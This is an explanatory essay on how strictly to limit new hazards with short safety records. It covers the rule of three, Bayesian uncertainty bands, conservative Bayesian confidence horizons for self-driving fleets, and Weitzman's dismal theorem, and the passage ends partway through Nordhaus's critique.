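# Hazards with little operating history: how strict their limits should be and when limits can relax

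## What a safety record can and cannot show

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as an aircraft engine that may stop in flight, a reactor core, or a drug with an unnoticed side effect. Regulators and companies control hazards by restricting how people use them. For an old hazard, they can draw on its operating history, which records its use in hours, flights, patients or requests, and the failures that occurred. A new hazard has little such history. A new airliner may have flown a few thousand hours without a serious accident, and a new AI model may have answered requests for a few weeks. Regulators and companies still have to decide how strictly to restrict a new hazard, and later what evidence would justify easing the restrictions.

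A system's failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use that it would produce in the very long run. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so analysts estimate it from the operating history and give an uncertainty band, the range that probably contains the true rate. A tolerance is the highest level of risk that a regulator or company will accept. A provisional limit is a restriction on use, such as a cap on the number of patients, that a regulator imposes while there is little evidence and plans to revise as more arrives.

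Estimating a risk and setting a limit on it are separate jobs. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) treats how safe a critical system must be as a question for society, usually acting through regulators who weigh benefits against costs. Engineers then have to make the system that safe and demonstrate that they have done so. His example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where the main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it could not support that figure, though it could support one in 1,000. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant, which also has a much simpler hard-wired backup, then showed that one in 1,000 was good enough. The requirement was therefore relaxed even though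 the evidence about the software had not improved.

A regulator who lifts a restriction after a year without accidents may believe the risk is smaller than it looked, or may have become willing to accept more risk. That record is evidence about the size of the risk, but not about how much risk is acceptable.

### The rule of three

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes an imagined hospital that runs short of heart-monitoring beds and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary wards. After six months and 100 such patients, none of them has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

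They can show roughly how high it might be. Suppose that every patient has the same probability p of an arrest and that one patient's outcome has no effect on another's. The chance that n patients all escape is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, a run of 100 clean cases would be nearly impossible, at about 3 chances in 100,000. If p were 1%, such a run would happen more than a third of the time. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which the clean run would have only a 5% chance:

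(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 100 patients and no arrests, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln(0.01) ≈ −4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons for any n above 30, as a caution against reading too much into reported complication rates of zero. Drug regulators call for the same calculation when a side effect never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. The formula gives an upper bound rather than a best estimate, so the result can overstate how common an unseen side effect is.

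Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that 95% confidence in a bound means a system with a failure rate above it would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. Calculating the probability that the system meets the bound requires a Bayesian method, which also needs a judgment from before the test about how reliable the system is likely to be.

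### Matching the average driver

A well-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on United States roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than this. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would cover about 22 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet, then the most prominent, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015.

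More common events are far easier to measure. American drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The same division shows that a fleet could demonstrate it matches that rate with about 4 million injury-free miles.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. It assumes that nobody dies during the test, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. It also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same, although developers normally update their vehicles during road testing, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The human average is also an easy benchmark, because it includes bad drivers and motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human rate, so the cars would need still more miles to show that they match it.

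### Why a clean record leaves a wide band

The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. For a lower bound, an analyst can use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution (the probabilities the analyst assigns to possible failure rates before seeing the record) and updates it with the evidence. When the analyst has little prior information, one common choice is the Jeffreys prior. It gives consistent answers whether the analyst works in failures per hour or hours per failure, and it adds about as much information as half a failure would.

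For a failure rate λ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√λ. The probability of seeing k failures in n uses is proportional to λᵏe^(−λn). Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution, proportional to λ^(k − ½)e^(−λn). The table gives the range containing the middle 90% of this distribution.

| Failures in n uses | Low end of band | High end of band | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
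| 0 | 0.002/n | 1.9/n | nearly 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.18/n | 3.9/n | 22 |
| 3 | 1.1/n | 7.0/n | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.8/n | 16.3/n | 2.8 |
| 100 | 85/n | 118/n | 1.4 |

After 1,000 flights without a failure, the true failure rate probably lies between 2 in a million and 1.9 in a thousand. After a million such flights, it probably lies between 2 in a billion and 1.9 in a million. Both ends of the range have fallen by a factor of 1,000, so the top is still nearly 1,000 times the bottom. The ratio stays the same because, with no failures, the updated distribution of the rate λ after n flights is proportional to λ^(−½)e^(−λn). Measured in units of 1/n, with x = λn, the distribution is proportional to x^(−½)e^(−x), which does not depend on n. More flights without a failure therefore change the distribution's scale but not its shape.

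Only failures narrow the band relative to the estimated rate. Kalra and Paddock show this with classical statistics by calculating how many miles it would take to estimate a fatality rate to within 20%. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100. Safer cars would take longer because deaths would be less frequent.

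A regulator who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some tolerance can check the top of the band, which falls steadily as failure-free use accumulates. The band's width matters when the regulator wants to know how far below the tolerance a system lies, or which of two systems with clean records is safer. The width also affects the expected failure rate, which is the average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities. After a clean record, the expected rate is 0.5/n, more than twice the median of 0.23/n, because unlikely but high rates pull it up.

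The factor of 1,000 is partly a product of the prior. An analyst who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets a band from about 0.05/n to 3/n, a factor of 58. The upper ends of the two bands are close, but the lower ends differ by a factor of 26. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the analyst's choice of prior. The prior also affects predictions. Littlewood recounts that he and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that, after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will survive the same number again. The equal-likelihood prior gives this result, while the Jeffreys prior gives 71%.

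Either way, the ratio of the top of the band to the bottom stays the same as failure-free use accumulates. It changes only if the analyst has a reason to rule out very low rates from the start. With cars there is a reason, because a tyre can burst however good the software is, and Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of about one death in 10¹⁵ miles. On the Jeffreys calculation, the bottom of the band would not reach that floor until the cars had driven about two trillion miles without a death, which is most of a year's driving for the United States.

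### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers had worked through this problem long before self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock's paper doesn't mention its two aerospace predecessors, published almost 25 years earlier by Littlewood and Strigini and by two NASA engineers.

Airliner rules in the United States and Europe require that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the service life of an aircraft type. Regulators take this to mean a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and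 Finelli calculated the expected wait for the first failure at a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy of the system would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

One way round the problem they considered was to test a program, repair each bug as it turns up, and extrapolate the improvement. In one set of experiments, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend is also unlikely to continue so steadily. Common faults show up early and rare ones late, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the one before. Littlewood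 cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and he concludes that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free use since the last repair.

Engineers who build redundant systems can assume that electrically isolated hardware components fail more or less independently, but they cannot assume this of separately written versions of a program. Suppose that separate teams write three versions and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often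 than independence would predict. Designers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.

Testing also cannot establish that a particular set of versions is independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would conclude that the system was several hundred times safer than it is.

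A system that runs rarely but can be tested quickly is an exception. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 16 months. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Testing is more practical for a reactor's protection system, which acts only on demand and has more modest targets. By Littlewood's figures, 4,600 failure-free demands give 99% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 give the same confidence for once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell B software.

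### What regulators accept instead

For design faults in software, Western aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that they followed good practice, not to prove the one-in-a-billion figure statistically. Manufacturers do this mainly by complying with DO-178C, an industry guideline on developing and checking airborne software (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). An earlier edition, DO-178B, explained that it set no numerical target because the available methods for estimating software errors did not yield results that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient, because little data links particular development methods to failure rates in service, and such data would describe only the average product.

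The British nuclear regulator asks for an argument with two "legs", which are evidence of excellent production and a set of independent checks that includes statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this the more realistic approach, but note that it has mostly been used for systems whose individual targets are modest because other layers of protection back them up.

An assessor can also include evidence from before operation in the statistics, as a Bayesian prior. If the assessor is already 90% sure that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than the target of roughly one death per 100 million miles, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to raise the probability that it meets the target to 95%, compared with 275 million miles in the classical calculation. This reduction depends on the initial 90%, which the assessor has to justify from simulation, design reviews and the record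 of similar systems. Any doubt about that justification increases the required mileage.

A system may be far safer than anyone can show before it enters service. Littlewood notes that the later records of recent civil aircraft confirmed engineers' earlier claims about them, but adds that equally competent engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. Kalra and Paddock expected the uncertainty about self-driving cars to persist even with new test methods, and they urged governments to write rules designed from the start to change as the technology develops.

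## The case for starting strict and relaxing with evidence

One view is that a regulator's first limits on a new system should be strict, because its safety case may contain a mistake nobody has found, and should relax as failure-free use makes such a mistake less likely. The most developed version of this argument comes from Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini of the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, who have calculated how much risk an undiscovered mistake adds and how quickly failure-free use removes it.

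### The chance that the safety claim is wrong

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that safety claims such as the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners occasionally prove badly wrong, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Regulators continue to monitor systems once they are in service partly for this reason. But the three researchers found hardly any technical work on how the chance that such a claim is wrong should change the risk estimate.

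They propose a weighted average. Let qL be the claimed failure rate, pL the probability that the claim is true, and qH the worst failure rate that the assessor thinks possible if the claim is false. The probability of an accident on the next flight is then at most

pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

In their example, the claimed rate is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the worst rate is one in a thousand:

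0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The answer, about one in 100,000, is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the second product, the doubt term. Suppose 100 new aircraft types have equally good safety cases, but one of those cases is wrong. If each type makes 1,000 flights, the expected number of accidents is about 0.0001 for the 99 sound types combined and one for the unsound type. Nobody knows beforehand which type is unsound, so an assessor has to give all 100 the same average risk.

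The table shows what happens to the bound when one number in the example changes.

| Change | qL | pL | qH | Bound for the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Claimed rate 1,000 times lower | 10⁻¹² | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Claimed rate 100 times higher | 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of error ten times lower | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
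| Worst rate ten times lower | 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Lowering the chance of error reduces the bound almost in proportion, but lowering the claimed rate barely changes it. The two contribute equally only when the chance of error has fallen to about one in a million. A more ambitious claim can even raise the bound if the argument for it is harder to check. For example, if the assessor's confidence drops from 99% to 98%, the bound doubles, whatever the new claimed rate.

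The worst rate, qH, is hard to justify, and a cautious assessor may refuse to assume any figure below 1, which means failure every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out this case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. To treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as a safe figure, the assessor must then be 99.91% sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Their interest came from the licensing of Sizewell B, where some of those involved seem to have reasoned that if they were reasonably confident in the original target, they could safely treat the weaker one as true. Nobody had stated what level of confidence counted as reasonable. Members of a later government study group suggested that the British principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable should have a counterpart for confidence, but nobody had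 adopted the idea by 2011.

An assessor can rely less on qH by preparing fallback claims. If the claim of a one-in-a-billion rate is false, there may still be good evidence for a rate of one in a million, perhaps because a separate layer of protection would catch most failures. The assessor can then assign part of the doubt to each fallback rate, leaving less at the worst rate.

### How failure-free use shrinks the doubt

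By Bayes' rule, an accident-free record raises the probability that a safety claim is true, because such a record is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. But qH, the failure rate assumed if the claim is false, has to be revised as the record grows. After 10,000 clean flights, a failure rate of one in a thousand is no longer believable, since a system that bad would have had about one chance in 22,000 of completing them all without an accident, but a rate of one in 10,000 still is. An assessor who kept using the higher rate would conclude far too soon that the claim was almost certainly true.

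The City researchers' solution is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits this statement and gives the worst result given the observed record.

The 2011 paper proved that the worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. One is the claimed rate qL, with probability pL. The other is some higher rate z, with probability 1 − pL. After n failure-free uses, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on z by about e^(−nz), the chance that a system with that failure rate would have survived them. If the remaining doubt is small, its contribution to the risk of the next use is then roughly

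(1 − pL) × z × e^(−nz) ÷ pL

The assessor takes the value of z that makes this largest. The product z × e^(−nz) peaks at z = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e × n), with e ≈ 2.718. The bound on the expected failure rate is therefore approximately

qL + (1 − pL) ÷ (pL × e × n)

After n uses without a failure, the hidden flaw that adds most to the risk is one that would cause about one failure in n uses. A flaw that causes failures much more often would probably have caused one already, and one that causes them much less often would do little harm.

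An example from Bishop and colleagues can be used to check the approximation. An assessor has 80% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and, by their calculation, needs 1,000 accident-free uses to believe a bound of one in 10,000. For 1,000 uses, the formula gives a doubt term of 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 2.718 × 1,000), or 0.000092. Adding the claimed rate of 0.00001 gives 0.000102, and including the small term that the approximation drops lowers this to 0.000095. Both results are close to the bound of 0.0001, so they agree with the paper's figure.

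Once there is a record, raising confidence in a claim still lowers the bound more than strengthening the claim does. After 1,000 clean uses, a claim ten times stronger at the same 80% confidence would lower the bound by only about a tenth, while raising the confidence to 90% would roughly halve it. Reaching a bound of one in 10,000 would take about 1,000 clean uses at 80% confidence, about 450 at 90%, and about 40 at 99%.

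The 2011 paper tabulates the full calculation for a claimed rate of 0.0005, with no trusted limit on how bad the system might be if the claim is false.

| Failure-free uses | 90% prior confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

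The first few uses bring the largest gains because they rule out systems that would fail almost every time. After that, the doubt term falls in inverse proportion to the length of the record, so reaching a very low target takes a long time. In the airliner example, the bound of one in 100,000 would fall to about 4 in 10 million after 10,000 accident-free flights, and to about 5 in a billion after a million. The doubt term would take 3.7 million accident-free flights to fall to the claimed rate.

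The bound can never drop below the claimed rate, qL, however long the record, because the worst prior puts all the favourable probability at that rate. The 2011 paper regards this as too pessimistic to match what a real expert would believe after a very long clean run. One remedy is to assign some probability to the system having no dangerous design faults, which is plausible for very simple software that engineers have checked by formal proof. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of the 0.0005 claim and 90% sure that the system is fault-free. After 1,000 clean uses the bound is then 0.000027, compared with 0.00052 in the table.

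### The confidence horizon

The calculation so far covers only the next use. A company deciding whether to run a fleet for another year needs to know the chance of getting through the whole year without an accident. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to put a lower bound on that chance for a system that may be fault-free. A fault-free system never fails through a design fault, so a system with probability P of being fault-free has at least probability P of getting through any amount of future use without such a failure. In the paper's example, a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, engineers would have to show either a failure rate of one in 100,000 demands or a 90% probability that the system is fault-free.

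A clean record improves on P. Let s be the chance that a flawed system would have survived the use so far, and suppose the company now wants to run it for k times as much use again. The flawed system would survive the past and the future together with probability s^(1+k). By Bayes' rule, the chance of an accident in the future period is

(1 − P) × (s − s^(1+k)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × s)

Nobody knows s, so the assessor again uses the worst value, which is about 0.69 when P = 0.92 and k = 5. The clean record then lowers the probability that the system is flawed from 8% to about 5.7%. A flawed system has an 84% chance of an accident in the next period, which is five times as long as the past one. The overall chance of an accident in that period is therefore 5.7% × 84%, or 4.8%, so the company can be 95% confident of no accident.

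The expression depends on the ratio k, not the length of the record, so a thousand clean trips support 5,000 more, and a million support 5 million. In their 2022 paper on self-driving fleets, Bishop and colleagues call this supported amount of future use the confidence horizon. It allows much more use than Littlewood and Strigini's result, which gives a 50:50 chance of surviving the same amount of use again, because it starts from a 92% probability that there is nothing to go wrong.

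The horizon is an amount of use, and a growing fleet gets through it faster. Suppose that a factory puts r vehicles on the road each year and each is used at a rate u. After t years there are r × t vehicles. The fleet has grown steadily from zero, so its average size has been half of that, and its total use is

½ × r × u × t²

If the horizon is k times the past use, the fleet reaches the end of it when total use is k + 1 times what it was at time t. Let T be the date when that happens. Then

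½ × r × u × T² = (k + 1) × ½ × r × u × t²

The production rate and the use per vehicle cancel, leaving T = √(k + 1) × t. The time remaining, T − t, is (√(k + 1) − 1) × t, or about 1.45t for k = 5. After one accident-free year, the company's 95% confidence extends about 17 months ahead, whereas with a fleet of constant size it would extend five years.

The next table shows the prior probability of fault-freeness that Bishop and colleagues calculate for 95% confidence of no accident. The horizon for each kind of fleet is expressed as a multiple of the time elapsed.

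| Prior probability of no faults | Horizon, constant fleet | Horizon, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 9.05 |
| 0.93 | 10 | 2.32 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. If the company has produced vehicles at a steady rate for five years, its horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second, identical factory would cut the horizon to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production instead would cut it to 4.5 years. After three more accident-free years at the quadrupled rate, the horizon would return to 7.2 years.

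### A cap that rises with the record

Together these results imply a rule for provisional limits. The regulator chooses how much risk of an accident to accept over the next period and caps use in that period at k times the failure-free use so far. Bishop and colleagues sketch how this might work for a self-driving car whose developer has 80% confidence in its safety and accepts a 10% chance of an accident during testing, which gives k = 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. The fleet then has 13 vehicle-months of accident-free driving, which supports 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months before the developer needs to recalculate. If there have still been no accidents, the longer record will allow a longer period.

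A cap written in calendar time would be a poor substitute for one based on the amount of operation, because a growing fleet accumulates operation faster. In another example, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted site, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. With k = 5, it has 95% confidence for another ten years at that fleet size. If it adds ten vehicles a month, the same confidence lasts only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the period of confidence from falling below about 15 months.

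The tolerated risk stays the same, and the permitted use rises because doubt about the system has shrunk. This bears on the objection that strict early limits count uncertainty twice. The total risk is also limited from the start. If the system has a 92% probability of being fault-free, its chance of ever having an accident through a design fault is at most 8%, however many times the regulator raises the cap.

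The rule cannot authorise the first use, because five times zero operating history is zero. In the 92% case, the worst-case risk of starting operation is the full 8%, above the 5% tolerance. The first period therefore has to be justified by other evidence, such as realistic testing where a failure hurts nobody, or by a decision to accept more risk for a short time. Strigini and Povyakalo describe a protection system with a 90% probability of being fault-free that will face 100 demands in its life. Passing 1,000 test demands without failure before it enters use raises its chance of a failure-free life above 95%.

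Independent checks, like operating experience, should loosen the limit if they reduce the chance that the safety case is wrong, because the doubt term depends on that chance. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly, so that they can base pL and qH on something firmer than judgment.

### Whether uses are independent and the system stays the same

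Like the rule of three, these calculations treat each use as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues accept that successive car trips aren't independent, but consider the approximation tolerable when accidents are rare. There is reason for more caution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites calculations by Salako and Zhao that allow failures and successes to be correlated, in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results significantly. In the extreme case where every ten uses were one situation repeated, 1,000 clean uses would count as only 100, and the doubt term would be ten times larger.

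Past uses must also resemble future ones. Driving in summer is a poor guide to driving in winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a company plans to sell. This is a particular problem for a cap that rises with the record, because the regulator relies on an early record from few vehicles in few places to permit use in many more. Besides counting uses, a sensible regulator would have to define which conditions the record covers and start the cap low again when the system moves to new ones.

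The system has to stay the same too. This is realistic for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where engineers follow the traditional rule of changing critical functions as little as possible. For self-driving cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues say the basic model would hold only for the short periods between upgrades, unless a developer can show convincingly that each change leaves the car at least as safe. In that case, the earlier version's record could still count.

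Keeping a failure on the record after a repair can be stricter than discarding the record and counting again from zero, which Littlewood suggested for repaired programs. Salako and Muhammad point to an example from a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and David Wright, in which a system has to handle 4,602 demands without failure to pass a test. If it fails once, starting again means another 4,602 demands after the repair. Keeping both the failure and the earlier successes, and assuming that the repair made no difference, raises the total to 9,229 demands, more than starting again would require wherever in the test the failure occurred.

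### Whether anyone can defend the prior

The amount of future use that this method supports is very sensitive to the assessor's prior confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults. For 95% confidence of no accident, a prior of 0.82 supports as much future use as the record already contains, a prior of 0.92 supports five times as much, and a prior slightly above 0.95 supports unlimited use with no record at all. Two competent assessors could easily differ by ten percentage points on this prior. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that for long periods of future use, the confidence comes mostly from the prior.

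Such judgments have little support. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. A better argument would start from the record of the same organisation's earlier products, or from data on what share of faults each kind of check catches. Both are limited because nobody can be certain that an earlier product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as nearly fault-free and carrying the remaining doubt through the calculation. They admit that the data needed on development methods is not widely available.

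Failures are too rare for ordinary statistics to fill this gap, so *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed testing the theory by experiment, including the step from following a standard to having a given level of confidence that the software is fault-free.

A prior that looks cautious can still produce optimistic predictions. For example, an assessor might assume that, if the system has faults, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This implies an average failure rate of 50% for a faulty system, which sounds pessimistic. But a system that bad would fail almost immediately, so a few successes make the assessor nearly certain that there are no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo show that the resulting predictions are far more optimistic than the worst case.

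Salako and Muhammad show how much failure-free operation is needed when the prior gives almost no help. Their assessor starts with a one in 10,000 probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and wants 99% confidence that the system will handle its next 46 demands. Worst-case reasoning then requires 46,861 failure-free demands, or about 1,000 for each future one, and an ordinary uniform prior requires 4,602. In the 2022 calculations, an assessor with a 53% prior probability of fault-freeness would need only about 25 past uses for each future one to reach the same 99%. The prior is therefore the main point of contention, because someone who accepts a prior of 0.92 will think the cap can rise quickly, while someone who accepts no such prior will want it to stay low for a very long time.

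For complex systems that rely on machine learning, Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that the system is free of faults. They suggest that such confidence could be justified for a simple safety monitor, for instance one that brakes when a sensor detects a fixed obstacle, if the vehicle works in a controlled setting. On public roads, dangerous situations are too varied for a simple monitor to recognise. An assessor could instead claim a very low failure rate, but then failure-free operation could not bring the estimate below that rate. An assessor who began with a claim of one in 1,000 would still predict one in 1,000 after a billion failure-free uses. To lower the estimate further, the developer has to strengthen the claim with other evidence, such as simulation and formal checks, while operation continues.

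Finally, the basic version of the method assumes that no accident happens. One failure proves that the system was not fault-free, and without other evidence, the worst-case confidence in its future falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic, because when a product reputed to have no design faults fails because of one, engineers withdraw it, find the fault and build a new argument. This reasoning works less well for cars in general use, where even an acceptably safe model will eventually have an accident. A car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of having had one after 10 million, and an even chance after 70 million. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommended their method for the early period of such a fleet. They left open how to assess the fleet between that period and the point when there are enough accidents for ordinary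 statistics to measure the rate.

Salako and Muhammad have since extended the worst-case calculation to records that contain failures. Their assessor with the weak prior needs 52,320 demands in total if the system fails on one of them, and 75,760 if it fails on two. The assessor can regain the required confidence after a failure only if they said at the start how likely the system was to be very reliable but not perfect. For some starting beliefs, no amount of later success will restore that confidence after a single failure.

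## The case that experience cannot settle the worst case

The cap that rises with the record depends on how often accidents happen, not on how bad they can be. That matters little for a hazard that kills at most a few hundred people at a time. But if nobody can put an upper bound on the worst outcome, a few enormous accidents may account for most of the expected harm, and a short record is unlikely to contain any of them. Some economists and philosophers conclude that limits on such hazards should stay strict even after a long period without accidents.

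### How a few observations give a fat tail

The best-known mathematical version of this argument comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to protect an uncertain future. In his model, consumption today is 1, future consumption after all climate damage is C, and Y = ln C. If Y is 0, consumption has not changed, and if Y is −5, it has fallen to less than 1% of today's level.

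An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman sets its value at C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk and is often put at about 2. With η = 2, the unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Apart from a discount for time, what people today should pay for one guaranteed unit in the future is the average of this value over all possible futures:

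E[e^(−ηY)] = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of Y. If Y is normally distributed with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average is e^(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is finite. Economists have used this formula in thousands of applications.

Weitzman then supposes that nobody knows s, so a forecaster has to estimate it from n past observations. The forecaster starts with a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means more advance knowledge that very wide spreads are unlikely. After Bayes' rule has combined the prior with the observations, many values of s remain possible. The forecast for Y is therefore an average of many normal curves, some of them very wide, and the wide ones supply nearly all the probability far from the centre. The average is a Student-t distribution:

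f(y) ∝ (1 + (y − μ)² ÷ (n × v))^(−(n + k)/2)

where v is the variance of the observations. Near the centre it looks almost normal. Far from the centre it shrinks only as a power of the distance, whereas the normal curve shrinks faster than exponentially. Statisticians call this slow decline a fat tail. The table shows the chance of an outcome at least a given distance below the mean, with k = 1.

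| Distance below the mean | Spread known exactly | Estimated from 100 observations | Estimated from 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 1.3 million |

The last step is to use this forecast to compute the average. As y falls, the value of an extra unit, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. The exponential growth eventually outweighs the shrinking probability, so the average has no finite value. With η = 2, the product of the two starts growing once y is roughly (n + k)/2 below the mean. For ten observations that is about 5.5 below, where consumption is 0.4% of today's. For a hundred observations it is about 50 below, and no finite number of observations removes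 this point.

Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. He proves it for almost any starting curve, including curves that would rule out unlimited losses if their scale were known. The theorem holds because data come mostly from the middle of a distribution, so they give little information about how often events far outside past experience occur. He concludes that, other things being equal, a tiny probability of catastrophe should get more weight the less precisely it is known.

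His own climate figures show how vague such probabilities can be. He used 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to estimate a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases that warming would itself release from soils and permafrost, he put the chances at roughly 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He called these estimates unbelievably crude and argued that their crudeness was a large part of the problem.

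### Whether losses have a ceiling

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), another climate economist, William Nordhaus, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. The proof requires the value of extra consumption to rise steeply and without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also requires a prior that puts enough probability on very large values of the spread s, because a prior that falls faster than any power of s gives a finite answer. Most importantly, losses must have no upper limit.

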